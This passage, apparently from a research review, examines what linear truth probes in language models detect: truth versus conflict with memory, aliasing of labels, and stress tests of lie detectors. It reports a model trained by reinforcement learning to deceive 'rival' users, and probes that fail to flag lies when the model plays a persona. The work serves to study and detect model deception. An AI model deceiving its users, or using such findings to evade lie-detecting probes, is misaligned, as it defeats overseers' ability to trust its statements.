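| repeat the model's error | 1,600 of 1,600 (100%) | 0 of 400 (0%) | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) |
| give a third answer | 1,600 of 1,600 (100%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) |

A perfect truth detector would score 100% in every cell. If researchers drop the 200 questions, both detectors score 100%. If they keep the questions but report only overall accuracy, the conflict detector scores 80% or 90% and could easily be mistaken for a decent truth probe with some noise. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy on the 200 questions separately.

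A perfect conflict detector's overall accuracy as a truth detector depends on how much the model knows. If the model answers a share k of the questions correctly, that accuracy is k when the false passages repeat the model's errors and (1 + k)/2 when they give a third answer. For Llama 2 7B, which answers 24.1% of PopQA questions correctly, the two accuracies would be 24% and 62%.

False passages that repeat the model's error make the better test, because a conflict detector scores 0% on them and a truth detector scores 100%. If the false passage instead gives a third answer, neither correct nor the model's own, the conflict detector flags both the true and the false passage and scores 50%. This result is harder to interpret, because a truth probe that doesn't work on obscure questions would also score about 50%.

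A real probe may respond to both truth and conflict with memory. Suppose its score goes up by 3 if the passage is false and by 1 if the passage conflicts with memory. When memory is right, the false passage scores 4 and the true one 0. When memory is wrong and the false passage repeats the error, the false passage scores 3 and the true one 1. The false passage scores higher in both cases, so AUROC is 1 on both kinds of question, even though conflict accounts for a quarter of the gap when memory is right. If the two weights were swapped, AUROC on the misremembered questions would be 0, even though the probe would still respond to truth.

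AUROC therefore shows only which of the two properties has more influence. If the two effects add up, the sizes of the gaps also show how much influence each has. In the example, the gap is 4 when memory is right and 2 when memory is wrong, so the weight on falsehood is half the sum of the gaps (3) and the weight on conflict is half the difference (1).

### Two statements under one passage

Another way to separate truth from conflict is to keep the passage the same and change the statement the probe classifies. The prompt contains the Lyon passage, followed by either "Paris is the capital of France" or "Lyon is the capital of France", and the probe reads the activations at the end of the statement.

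The passage conflicts with the model's memory in both prompts. A signal that detects only this conflict gives both statements the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, even if it did well on whole passages. A truth signal has to score the Paris statement as more likely to be true.

This test doesn't separate truth from every kind of agreement with memory. A signal for whether the *statement* matches the model's memory would also favour Paris. To separate that signal from truth, the test needs a question that the model gets wrong, such as the one about *The Cardinal*, together with a passage that gives the correct answer. The table shows which statement each signal would rate as more likely to be true:

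| What the signal tracks | Memory says Paris, passage says Lyon | Memory says Ransohoff, passage says Preminger |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the statement | Paris | Preminger |
| Whether the statement agrees with memory | Paris | Ransohoff |
| Whether the statement agrees with the passage | Lyon | Preminger |
| Whether the passage conflicts with memory | no difference | no difference |

Each of the four signals has a different pattern across the two columns, so both columns are needed to tell them all apart. The test also needs many questions, including some where the true answer is the less familiar name, because a probe might score Paris higher than Lyon only because Paris is more common in text.

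### The same problem in a deception game

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this ambiguity in an experiment with different labels. The system prompt tells the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with a single letter, using a new code set in each prompt, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that a letter doesn't always stand for the same value.

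Each prompt has two relevant labels, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes. These are the same for an ally and opposite for a rival. Ally prompts therefore correspond to questions on which the model's memory is correct, so that "false" and "conflicts with memory" coincide. Rival prompts correspond to questions on which the model's memory is wrong and the false passage repeats its error, so that "false" and "conflicts with memory" are opposites.

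A probe trained only on ally prompts is the same probe whichever label its designer had in mind. On rival prompts the two labels are opposites, so switching from one to the other swaps the groups that AUROC compares. With ties counted as one half, the two values must add up to one:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

This equation holds for any set of scores. Jayabahu confirmed it for 751 combinations of model set-up and layer, but that only checks the code. The equation means that a truth probe scoring far below 0.5 on a deceptive model predicts the prescribed answer very well, so the low score alone doesn't show that the model hides the truth or no longer represents it.

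For the main experiment, Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B on the game, rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The trained model gave a false answer to every rival prompt. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival prompts, averaged over three training runs. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

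Jayabahu then trained a new probe on ally and rival prompts together, labelled with the true bit. This *mixed fitting* removes the aliasing, because a probe that tracks the prescribed answer gets every rival prompt in the training data wrong. The new probe scored 1.000 on the same rival prompts in all three runs, so a linear probe could still recover the true bit at the final layer.

The new probe differs from the old one by more than a reversed sign. A reversed probe would rank the rival prompts correctly but the ally prompts backwards. In four of the trained models, the cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). Jayabahu compares the remedy to work by Bürger and colleagues (2024). They found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements also picks up whether a statement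 is affirmative or negated, and that adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

### Aliasing leaves both readings open

The result was similar in all five set-ups where reinforcement learning produced a model that deceived rivals almost every time. These set-ups covered three model families. The probes trained on ally prompts scored between 0.000 and 0.056 at the final layer, and the mixed probes scored 1.000.

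Two other models, Llama 3.1 8B (with different training settings) and Mistral 7B, learned to give rivals the same value regardless of the true bit. The labels coincided just as completely, but probes trained on these models' ally prompts still ranked the true bit mostly correctly on rival prompts, scoring 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Results also depended on the layer. In several of the models where the final-layer probe was reversed, a probe trained on ally prompts at an earlier layer scored 1.000.

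When two labels coincide in training, as truth and conflict labels can, the probe may still track the one its designer wanted. A truth probe trained on edited passages could therefore be tracking either truth or conflict, and its accuracy on such passages is not evidence for one over the other.

Jayabahu's comparison of frozen and refitted probes shows this most directly. It used Llama 3.1 8B without further training and 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally prompts with the default version, froze it, and applied it to the other 14 versions. Jayabahu also trained a new probe for each of those 14, again only on ally prompts. On rival prompts, the new probes' AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

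For one version of the instruction, the frozen probe and the new probe both classified every held-out ally prompt correctly. On the same rival prompts, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080. Someone with only ally prompts would have had no way to choose between them.

Freezing a probe doesn't solve the problem in general. Jayabahu also took mixed probes trained on prompts that state the bit and applied them to prompts where the model had to work out the bit. For the Gemma model trained to deceive, the frozen probes' AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although a probe trained on the new prompts reached 1.000 by layer 24.

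### Limits of the experiment

All the main results come from one game with single-letter answers. The prompt also states the bit, so the mixed probe may be detecting input copied to the last position rather than anything the model has worked out or treats as true.

Jayabahu tested this with prompts that give the lengths of two queues and a rule for deriving the bit from them. In a Gemma 2 9B model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. In the main experiment, where the prompt states the bit, it reached 1.000 by layer 4. Simply copying a token can't easily explain the delay. But this model deceived rivals only part of the time, and in one run the probe trained on ally prompts fell only to 0.374 at layer 40. When the model had to infer the bit, Jayabahu did not reproduce the contrast between scores near 0 and scores of 1.

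The mixed probe was also trained on about 700 prompts, some of them labelled rival prompts, compared with 350 for the ally probe. Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal numbers of prompts, so it isn't known how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. But the amount of data probably doesn't explain the reversal, because a probe with too little data should score closer to 0.5, and 0.006 is a nearly perfect ranking in the wrong order.

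The game also has no conflict between context and memory, since the model has nothing in memory about an invented access flag. The experiment supports the reasoning about labels that coincide, but it doesn't show how a truth probe trained on edited passages behaves.

### Mixed fitting for conflict data

Truth labels and conflict labels could be separated by keeping the questions the model misremembers in the training data and labeling their passages by truth. A probe that tracks conflict would then mislabel the passages for those questions. Adding a second signal for whether memory is wrong on the question wouldn't fix this. When the false passages repeat the model's errors, conflict indicates a false passage if memory is right and a true one if memory is wrong, and a weighted sum of the two signals can't reverse the effect of conflict from one question to another.

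A rule in Jayabahu's appendix helps estimate how much data such a test needs. If two labels agree on a share p of the prompts, finding n prompts where they disagree takes about n/(1 − p) prompts. For 25 disagreements, that means 100 prompts at 75% agreement, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%. If the labels always agree, no number of prompts is enough. Jayabahu gives 25 as the minimum for the test to be possible, and a precise estimate would need more.

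Jayabahu applies the rule to a common design for deception probes, in which researchers instruct the model to be honest or deceptive and use the instruction as the label. This label matches the model's behavior only when the model follows the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B lied on 11.8% of the relevant prompts under the honest instruction and on 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the label matched its behavior on (88.2% + 68.8%)/2, or 78.5%, of the prompts. Gemma 2 9B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model always followed the instruction, so for them the label matched on every prompt.

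Mixed fitting may be harder for facts than for the game. The game's prompt contains the true bit, so that information is available to a probe. If a model has never learned who produced *The Cardinal*, its activations may contain nothing that marks the Preminger passage as true. A mixed probe could fail on such questions even if the model clearly represents which claims it treats as true.

### Is truth, for a model, just agreement with memory?

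This leads to a serious objection to the whole argument. A model has no access to the world beyond its training data and its prompt, so at best it can represent what is true according to the information it has. If the answer in its memory is Ransohoff, then the Preminger passage is false according to that memory. On this view, "false" inside a model may only mean "conflicts with memory", and the two labels coincide because they describe the same property.

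The objection is particularly strong for lie detection. A model that names Ransohoff because it remembers Ransohoff is mistaken, but it isn't lying. A probe meant to catch lies should report what the model takes to be true, so it should rate that answer as true. The probe would then be behaving correctly when it scores 0% on the 200 misremembered questions in the worked example.

Much of this seems right, but it is incompatible with the claim that the probe can identify which documents are true. For *The Cardinal*, the probe would flag the correct passage but not one that repeats the model's mistake. Systems retrieve documents largely to fill gaps and correct errors in a model's memory, and in those cases the probe's output would mislead users.

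The objection also conflates what the model answers without a passage and what it takes to be true after reading the prompt. Conflict labels depend only on the closed-book answer, and the two can differ in at least three kinds of case.

A convincing correction is one case where truth and conflict with memory should separate. In an example from Kortukov and colleagues, a model answers from memory that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the document says it was cholera. Across six datasets and three models, the models kept their wrong answer from memory in only 0.1 to 6.2% of cases. Llama 2 7B switched to the correct answer 77% of the time on average, and most of its other answers were new errors. If the model now accepts cholera as the answer, a signal for what the model treats as true should rate the document as true. A signal for conflict with memory should still flag the document,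 because the model answered malaria without it.

The same thing can happen with a false passage. Xie and colleagues found that models usually accept a single coherent passage that contradicts their memory, whether or not it is true. A model persuaded by a passage saying that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France would treat the passage as true, although it is false and conflicts with the model's memory. The factual label and the conflict label would then agree, and the model's updated view would differ from both.

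A model may answer from the passage just because the prompt asks it to, so its answer doesn't prove that it now treats the passage as true. Luo and colleagues found some evidence of this in a multiple-choice test, where Gemini and two open-weight models pointed out the conflict noticeably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. The Gemini and Qwen models also sometimes flagged the conflict and then chose the document's answer anyway. A fair test would need questions that depend on the new fact without asking for it directly, such as whether mosquitoes spread the illness Tesla had in 1873.

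If a prompt contains only the claim "Lyon is the capital of France", there is no passage to conflict with memory, but a truth probe should still classify the claim as false. A defender of the objection could reasonably reply that the claim itself conflicts with memory. However, this changes the property from a relation between a passage and memory to a relation between a claim and memory. A probe trained on whole passages may have learned only the first relation, and its accuracy on passages wouldn't reveal this.

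A prompt can also contain a passage on something the model has no memory of. For example, whether Jayabahu's access flag is set to 1 depends only on the prompt. Likewise, the statement "According to the passage, the capital of France is Lyon" is true if the passage names Lyon as the capital, even though the passage conflicts with memory. A model that can judge such statements must use something other than agreement with its closed-book answers.

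In the last kind of case, the model's memory is uncertain. For example, given the question alone, the model might assign a probability of 0.35 to Paris and 0.34 to Lyon. The conflict label is still "yes" for the Lyon passage and "no" for the Paris passage, but a signal that tracks the model's estimate of truth should give both passages similar scores.

ChatGPT answered "Unknown" to 11% of the PopQA questions, and Xie and colleagues discarded those because there was no answer from memory for a passage to contradict. Any passage about these questions is still true or false, so the questions would be a useful addition to the test data for a truth probe.

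## How truth probes respond when a passage contradicts memory

When a prompt contains a passage, a truth probe's score for a statement could follow the facts, the model's memory, or the passage. Usually at least two of these agree, but all three can differ. Otto Preminger produced *The Cardinal*, the film from the earlier examples, while the model's memory has Martin Ransohoff as the producer, and a passage could credit an invented producer called Clara Voss. If the probe scored one statement for each name, it would give the highest score to Preminger if it follows the facts, Ransohoff if it follows memory, and Voss if it follows the passage.

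No published study seems to have run this test. Existing studies vary only one or two of the three factors, so each can provide evidence against some interpretations but can't establish which one is correct.

### Where truth directions come from

Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in 2022. It looks for a truth direction without any true or false labels. Each statement comes in two versions, one that affirms it and one that denies it, and CCS trains a linear probe p to treat them as opposites. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give the loss for one pair as

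[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations for the two versions. The first term is small when the two scores add up to one. The second penalises the easy solution of giving both versions 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 cost 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25.

Any other property that reverses when a statement is negated, such as whether most people believe the statement, would satisfy this loss equally well. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that unsupervised probes of this kind miss truth when another feature stands out more.

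Marks and Tegmark (2023) built their mass-mean probe from labeled statements. It subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the difference as the truth direction. They chose some of the statements to be simple and uncontroversial, so that the models would probably understand them. This keeps the data clean, but it also means that truth and agreement with the model's memory nearly always coincide in training. It is therefore an open question how the probe responds when the prompt also contains a passage.

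### Three ways a passage can change a score

Suppose that without a passage, a probe gives "Paris is the capital of France" a score of 3 and "Lyon is the capital of France" a score of −3. Adding the Lyon passage could change these scores in several ways:

| Effect of the passage | Paris statement | Lyon statement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Adds a conflict signal | 1 | −5 | 6 |
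| Reverses the model's assessment | −3 | 3 | −6 |
| Moves the truth direction | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the probe also responds to the conflict between the passage and memory. This conflict is the same for both statements, so the gap stays at 6. In the third row, the model treats Lyon as the capital. In the last row, the model separates the two statements as well as before but along a different direction, so the old probe detects only a small part of the difference.

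The gap between the two statements' scores is therefore more informative than either score alone. If the gap shrinks, training a new probe with passages in the prompt can show whether the direction has moved. The new training data must mix true and false passages, as in Jayabahu's mixed fitting, or the probe could learn to reverse its sign.

A drop in both scores isn't good evidence of conflict either, because a change of format can also lower them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained truth probes on plain text and then applied them to similar statements in a chat format. The probes still separated true statements from false ones nearly as well as a probe trained on the chat format, but their scores shifted. To attribute a shift to conflict, researchers would have to compare it with the shift caused by a passage of the same length and style that agrees with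 the model's memory.

### How far scores follow the context

Schouten and colleagues tested this with short premises instead of passages, using Llama 2 7B and 13B and two versions of OLMo 7B, one of them instruction-tuned. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and the prompt labels each premise "correct" or "incorrect". The probe then scores an answer, such as December or June.

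Their basic measure is the *premise effect*, the answer's score after affirmed premises minus its score with no premises. The average size of this effect is the probe's *premise sensitivity*. These are the average scores of two logistic regression probes on Llama 2 7B, for school science questions from a dataset called EntailmentBank:

| Probe training data | Right answer, premises affirmed | Right answer, premises denied | Wrong answer, premises denied | Wrong answer, premises affirmed |
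|---|---|---|---|---|
| No premises (layer 16) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Affirmed premises (layer 18) | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The premises are facts that the model has probably memorised, so a prompt that denies them contradicts its memory. December is still the right answer in the world and, presumably, in the model's memory. A probe that followed either the world or the model's memory should give the same scores as before. Instead, the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers falls from 0.54 to 0.18 for the first probe and from 0.82 to 0.20 for the second.

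An added conflict signal probably doesn't explain the smaller gap. Each score in the table combines the probe's outputs for "this answer is correct" and "this answer is incorrect", so a shift that affects both mostly cancels. The scores seem to follow the context, at least in part. The experiment doesn't rule out that the truth direction moved, which could also shrink the gap.

The gap doesn't reverse, nor should it, because denying that New York lies in the northern hemisphere removes a reason for choosing December without giving a strong reason for June. One of Schouten and colleagues' error scores measures how far an answer's score after denied premises stays on the affirmed side of its score with no premises. In units of the premise effect, this error is only 0.21 for the first probe and 0.08 for the second. Another error score measures the difference between affirmed and denied premises,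 which would be zero if the model ignored the labels and relied on its own assessment of each premise. It is 1.36 and 1.16 for the two probes, respectively.

The result is different on their other dataset, SNLI, which pairs descriptions of pictures, such as four children playing in water, with statements that may follow from them, such as "The children are wet". The model isn't given the picture, so it has nothing in memory to compare the description with. For a probe trained with affirmed premises, statements that follow from the description score 0.90 when the prompt labels the description correct and 0.81 when the prompt labels it incorrect. The probe may be responding to how well the two sentences fit together, and only slightly to whether the context presents the description as true.

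In its later layers, the instruction-tuned OLMo model responded more strongly to the labels than the base model did. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when it would otherwise represent them as false. If so, results from base models may underestimate how much a passage affects the chat models people use.

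Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested probes on full passages. They first trained four kinds of probe on bare facts, such as "The salmon is a fish", using layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. On one topic, every probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out statements, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 when the model's weights were random. The direction the probes found therefore comes from the model's training, not the probe. They then applied the probes to passage-based answers from the SciQ and BoolQ datasets and to the summaries in 998 article–summary pairs from the XSum news dataset.

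Bao and colleagues distinguish *factual correctness*, which depends on knowledge in the model's weights, from *grounding in context*. An answer that faithfully repeats a false passage is well grounded but factually wrong. They conclude that probes trained on facts also work for grounding, although they show the probes' grounding scores only in charts.

Data with unedited passages, such as SciQ and XSum, can't show whether the probes follow the passage or the model's memory. The passage nearly always supports the correct answer, and for SciQ's science questions that answer is often in memory too. XSum is more informative, since a model is unlikely to have memorized the details of a particular news story. But the true summaries come from the original dataset, while the false ones come from a collection of annotated machine-written summaries, so the probes might partly detect clumsy or unlikely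 text. These data also can't isolate a conflict signal, because the passages rarely contradict the model's memory.

In another of their experiments, the prompt contained five worked examples before a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Making three of the five wrong had almost the same effect on the probes as giving only correct ones. False text about one question therefore doesn't necessarily disturb a probe's score for another.

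### When a conversation reverses the scores

The clearest reversals come from long conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) put a yes-or-no question and an answer into the prompt of Gemma 3 27B and read the activations at the answer. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual one, then added up the differences to get what they call the *margin*. A negative margin means that the probe scores the wrong answers as more factual overall. A signal that shifts both answers' scores equally cancels out, as with the Paris and Lyon statements.

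Their first probe was trained on questions without prior conversation, and its classifications reversed when they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of inverted answers. The probe had apparently learned which answer was appropriate for the model to give, not which was factual. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, which is similar to mixed fitting.

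The new probe still reversed in ordinary conversation. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two scripted conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it makes claims about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. For basic science questions, the margin stayed roughly the same. For questions on the conversation's topic, it became negative. Gemma's own answers changed too:

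| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, after either conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

Neither the world nor the model's weights changed, so these scores depend on something in the context. An added conflict signal can't explain the reversal, but something like one may also be present, because after the consciousness conversation the scores of both answers moved towards "non-factual" as well as reversing. It is also unlikely that the truth direction changed in general, since the same probe still worked on science questions. The simplest explanation is that the activations for the topic's answers moved along a fixed truth direction. But without a new probe for those topics, the direction may still have changed more locally.

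What the text supports only partly explains the scores. They shifted much less after a science fiction story about a conscious language model than after the conversation. When two copies of a model argued about consciousness, the scores moved back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, in which the representations adapt to the part the model is playing and don't necessarily reflect a change in its knowledge.

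This makes it hard to predict the effect of a retrieved document. The replayed conversations present false claims as the model's own earlier words, and the stories are openly fictional, but a retrieved passage about Lyon is neither the model's own words nor presented as fiction. Model size may also matter. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and largely absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, and many conflict studies use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

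### Text that should make no difference

Text that has no bearing on a statement can also change its score. Schouten and colleagues tested this by replacing the premises with random characters or unrelated premises. For the EntailmentBank probe trained without premises, random characters moved the score 1.04 times as far as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as far. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58.

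The measure ignores the direction of each change. Irrelevant text may push some scores up and others down, while real premises push them in the correct direction more consistently. But for a single statement, a large change after a passage doesn't show that the model used the passage's content. Probes trained on bare facts, the usual kind of truth probe, are the most exposed to this problem.

In Llama 2 7B, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was better than chance but insensitive to the premises. Researchers therefore can't use an earlier layer to measure the model's assessment of a statement before the passage affects it. They have to run the statement again without the passage.

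### Does the truth direction move?

Adarsh and colleagues measured the direction itself. Their prompts contain a statement, with or without a passage, and tell the model either to support the statement or to refute it. One of the two completions is true and the other false. Subtracting the activations for the false completion from those for the true one, at the last position of the prompt, gives what they call a truth vector. Each statement has one vector without context, v(nc), and one with context, v(c). They compare the two by angle and by size:

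θ = arccos( v(c)·v(nc) / (‖v(c)‖ ‖v(nc)‖) )

relative magnitude = ‖v(c)‖² / ‖v(nc)‖²

An angle of 0° means the passage leaves the direction unchanged, and 90° means the two vectors are orthogonal. A relative magnitude above 1 means the passage pushes the true and false completions further apart. The paper's text describes this magnitude as a ratio of distances, but the formula squares the distances. If the formula is right, a value of 1.20 means the distance grows by about 10%, not 20%.

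The angle goes through three phases in all four models, which have 3 to 12 billion parameters:

1. In the early layers it is close to 90°. Truth probes do poorly there, so this may only mean that neither vector carries much information about truth yet.
2. It then drops sharply. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, the drop starts around layer 9 and reaches its lowest point near layer 15. In the two smaller models, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B, the low point comes at layers 20 to 25.
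3. After that it levels off or rises again, depending on the dataset. In every model except SmolLM3, it rises for passages that contradict memory.

The counter-memory passages come from ConflictQA and consistently produce larger angles than its memory-aligned passages. At the final layer of the Llama model, the counter-memory passages gave angles 13 to 22 degrees larger than five kinds of irrelevant text did. For the memory-aligned passages, the difference ranged from −10 to +2 degrees. The counter-memory passages are also longer, but length can't explain their difference from irrelevant text, because four of the five kinds matched the word count of the passage they replaced.

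Some "counter-memory" passages may not contradict the tested model's own memory. Adarsh and colleagues used a version of the dataset built with GPT-4, and they acknowledge that their much smaller models may lack the knowledge in question. They don't report a closed-book test, which would show whether the models have that knowledge.

The angle θ also can't show whether truth vectors follow the world, memory or context. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both vectors, so the angle between them doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. It measures how much a passage changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it.

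A signal for whether the completion agrees with the passage could produce the larger angles. A plain conflict signal can't, since it would be the same for both completions and disappear in the subtraction. Suppose the true-minus-false vector without context is (1, 0), and agreement with the passage adds (0.5, 0.5) to one of the completions. If the passage supports the true completion, the new vector is (1.5, 0.5), which is 18° from the original. If it supports the false completion, the new vector is (0.5, −0.5), which is 45° from the original. The counter-memory passage produces the larger angle even though neither of the two underlying directions has changed.

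In this example, the vector is also longer when the passage agrees with memory. Three of the four models show the same pattern, with higher relative magnitude at the final layer for memory-aligned passages (1.34 against 1.20 in Llama). SmolLM3 shows the opposite. The geometry is therefore compatible with either a truth direction that has moved or a fixed truth direction plus a signal for agreement with the passage.

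Even if the truth direction does change when a passage contradicts memory, the conflict may not be the cause. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that instructions in the prompt change the direction a probe finds, even without a contradicting passage. Instructions also affect which tasks the probe works on. Probes trained on arithmetic worked noticeably better on factual statements when the model was told to assess whether a statement is correct.

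### Moving a premise along the truth direction

Changing a model's activations can show whether its assessment of the context affects later statements. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, Schouten and colleagues pushed the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along the truth direction, without changing the words in the prompt. Scores for answers that follow from the premises then fell by up to about ten percentage points, while scores for answers that contradict them rose.

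The two kinds of answer moved in opposite ways, which suggests that a premise's position on the truth direction partly determines how the model assesses statements that depend on it. A conflict signal that spread to everything after the premises would have moved both the same way. The premise's effect would explain how an accepted passage can change the score of a later statement. But ten points is a modest effect, so much of a premise's influence probably comes through other mechanisms.

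Steering doesn't always work this way. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" to the chakra questions when there was no conversation, but towards "no" after the chakra conversation. In Jayabahu's deception game, the mixed probe recovered the true bit perfectly, but pushing the trained Gemma 2 9B model along that probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. So a direction that tracks truth well in one context may barely affect behaviour, or may have the opposite effect in another context.

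### Memory against the world

Testing whether a truth probe tracks the model's memory or the facts requires statements on which the model is wrong. Bao and colleagues included such statements in a test without passages. They sampled Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, of which 55.3% were correct, and kept the 80.3% that the truth probe rated as true. Of the answers they kept, 64.1% were correct. These figures imply that the probe accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. We would expect this if many of the wrong answers came from errors in the model's memory, but a weak probe would produce the same result.

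A stronger approach is to change the model's memory. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with a false claim, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In tests with linear probes, the model's representations of such claims often came to resemble those of genuine knowledge. The claims were still false, so this is good evidence that truth probes follow the model's memory when it disagrees with the facts. Claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, remained distinguishable from genuine knowledge.

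Slocum and colleagues also put the false claims in the system prompt, which is closer to a conflict passage. For each claim, they used the most convincing of 20 prompts written by Claude. The model then applied the claim in tasks such as writing code for an oven, but its representations of the claim remained distinct from those of genuine knowledge. This result favours memory over context, unlike the reversals in Gemma.

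Conflict could also make these representations distinct, since a prompted claim contradicts memory even if the model accepts it. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but it seems the prompted model hadn't really accepted the claims. It often abandoned them when another model argued against them, while the fine-tuned models usually kept theirs.

The closest test from 2026 uses a user's message instead of a passage. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was correct, then applied it, without further training, to the answer the model gave after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model replaced a wrong answer with the correct one and fell when it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. If the probe simply followed the context, its score should have risen in both cases whenever the new answer came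 from the user.

The score also rose on 79 of 80 questions when the user just asked again and the model repeated its wrong answer. Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether an answer persists, not whether it is true. The probe may instead partly track correctness but score all second answers higher, perhaps because the conversation already contains similar text. Comparing the rise for repeated wrong answers with the rise for repeated correct ones would help distinguish these explanations. The pattern may also be specific to the model. Results from Llama 3 8B support it once the answers are trimmed, but it didn't hold up on new questions in four other models.

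Tran also had Qwen judge whether its current answer was true. When the model had switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one, the probability it assigned to "true" dropped by about 0.85 on average, so it was repeating an answer it rated as probably false. The same could happen with an edited passage, so a low truth score on an answer copied from the context may accurately reflect the model's own assessment.

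## Tests that separate truth from the signals correlated with it

Researchers can test what a truth probe detects by using examples where truth and a correlated signal give opposite labels. Suppose every false answer follows an instruction and every true answer violates it. The probe's AUROC will then be near 1 if it tracks truth and near 0 if it tracks compliance with the instruction.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight earlier probes still flag false claims when the model plays a character who believes them. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. To establish that default answer, they sampled five answers per question and dropped the questions that the assistant got wrong.

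### True and false answers under one persona

Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. For example, the assistant says the 1969 Moon landing was real, while a conspiracy theorist character says the government filmed it on a Hollywood set.

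The eight earlier probes are all linear and differ mainly in their training data:

- One uses plain true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, following Marks and Tegmark.
- Two compare activations on the same facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful.
- One uses role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.
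- One asks the model "Did you lie?" after its answer and reads the activations at its yes or no.
- One uses about 130,000 replies from a dataset called DolusChat, where a truthful and a dishonest reply follow the same prompt.
- Two subtract the activations for "yes" and "no" after a single question, such as "Are you a helpful AI?"

Von Klinski and colleagues also made a version of the plain-facts probe for chat prompts.

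When each answer followed the prompt that produced it, five of the eight probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But all the false answers followed a persona prompt and all the true ones followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could get these scores just by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put both answers after the persona prompt, as if the conspiracy theorist had given both. Scores then fell from 0.901 to 0.328 for the "Did you lie?" probe and from 0.862 to 0.438 for one of the honesty-instruction probes.

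One possible cause of the failures under the persona is that the true answer is now text the model didn't write for that prompt. A control puts both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false answer is the one the model didn't write. Seven of the nine probes (counting the chat version) did better there than under the persona, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, so the presence of text the model didn't write doesn't explain the failures on its own.

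### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Under the persona prompt, the true answer is also the less likely one and the one that breaks the role. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each of three rival signals, with truth and the rival always opposed:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, and the conversation already contains many rounds of wrong answers. For the next question, the false answer was more likely than the true one in every pair.
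- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that the model is playing Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but that its reply may agree or disagree with her. The two answers are 42 and 13.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands a number in square brackets and asks for 7 + 6. The answer "(13)" is correct but in the wrong format, while "[11]" is wrong but in the right format. Other prompts demand round brackets.

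The compliance test has 400 answers and the other two have 200 each. These are some of the AUROC values for ranking true answers above false ones, on Llama unless the row says otherwise:

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Plain facts, chat version | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
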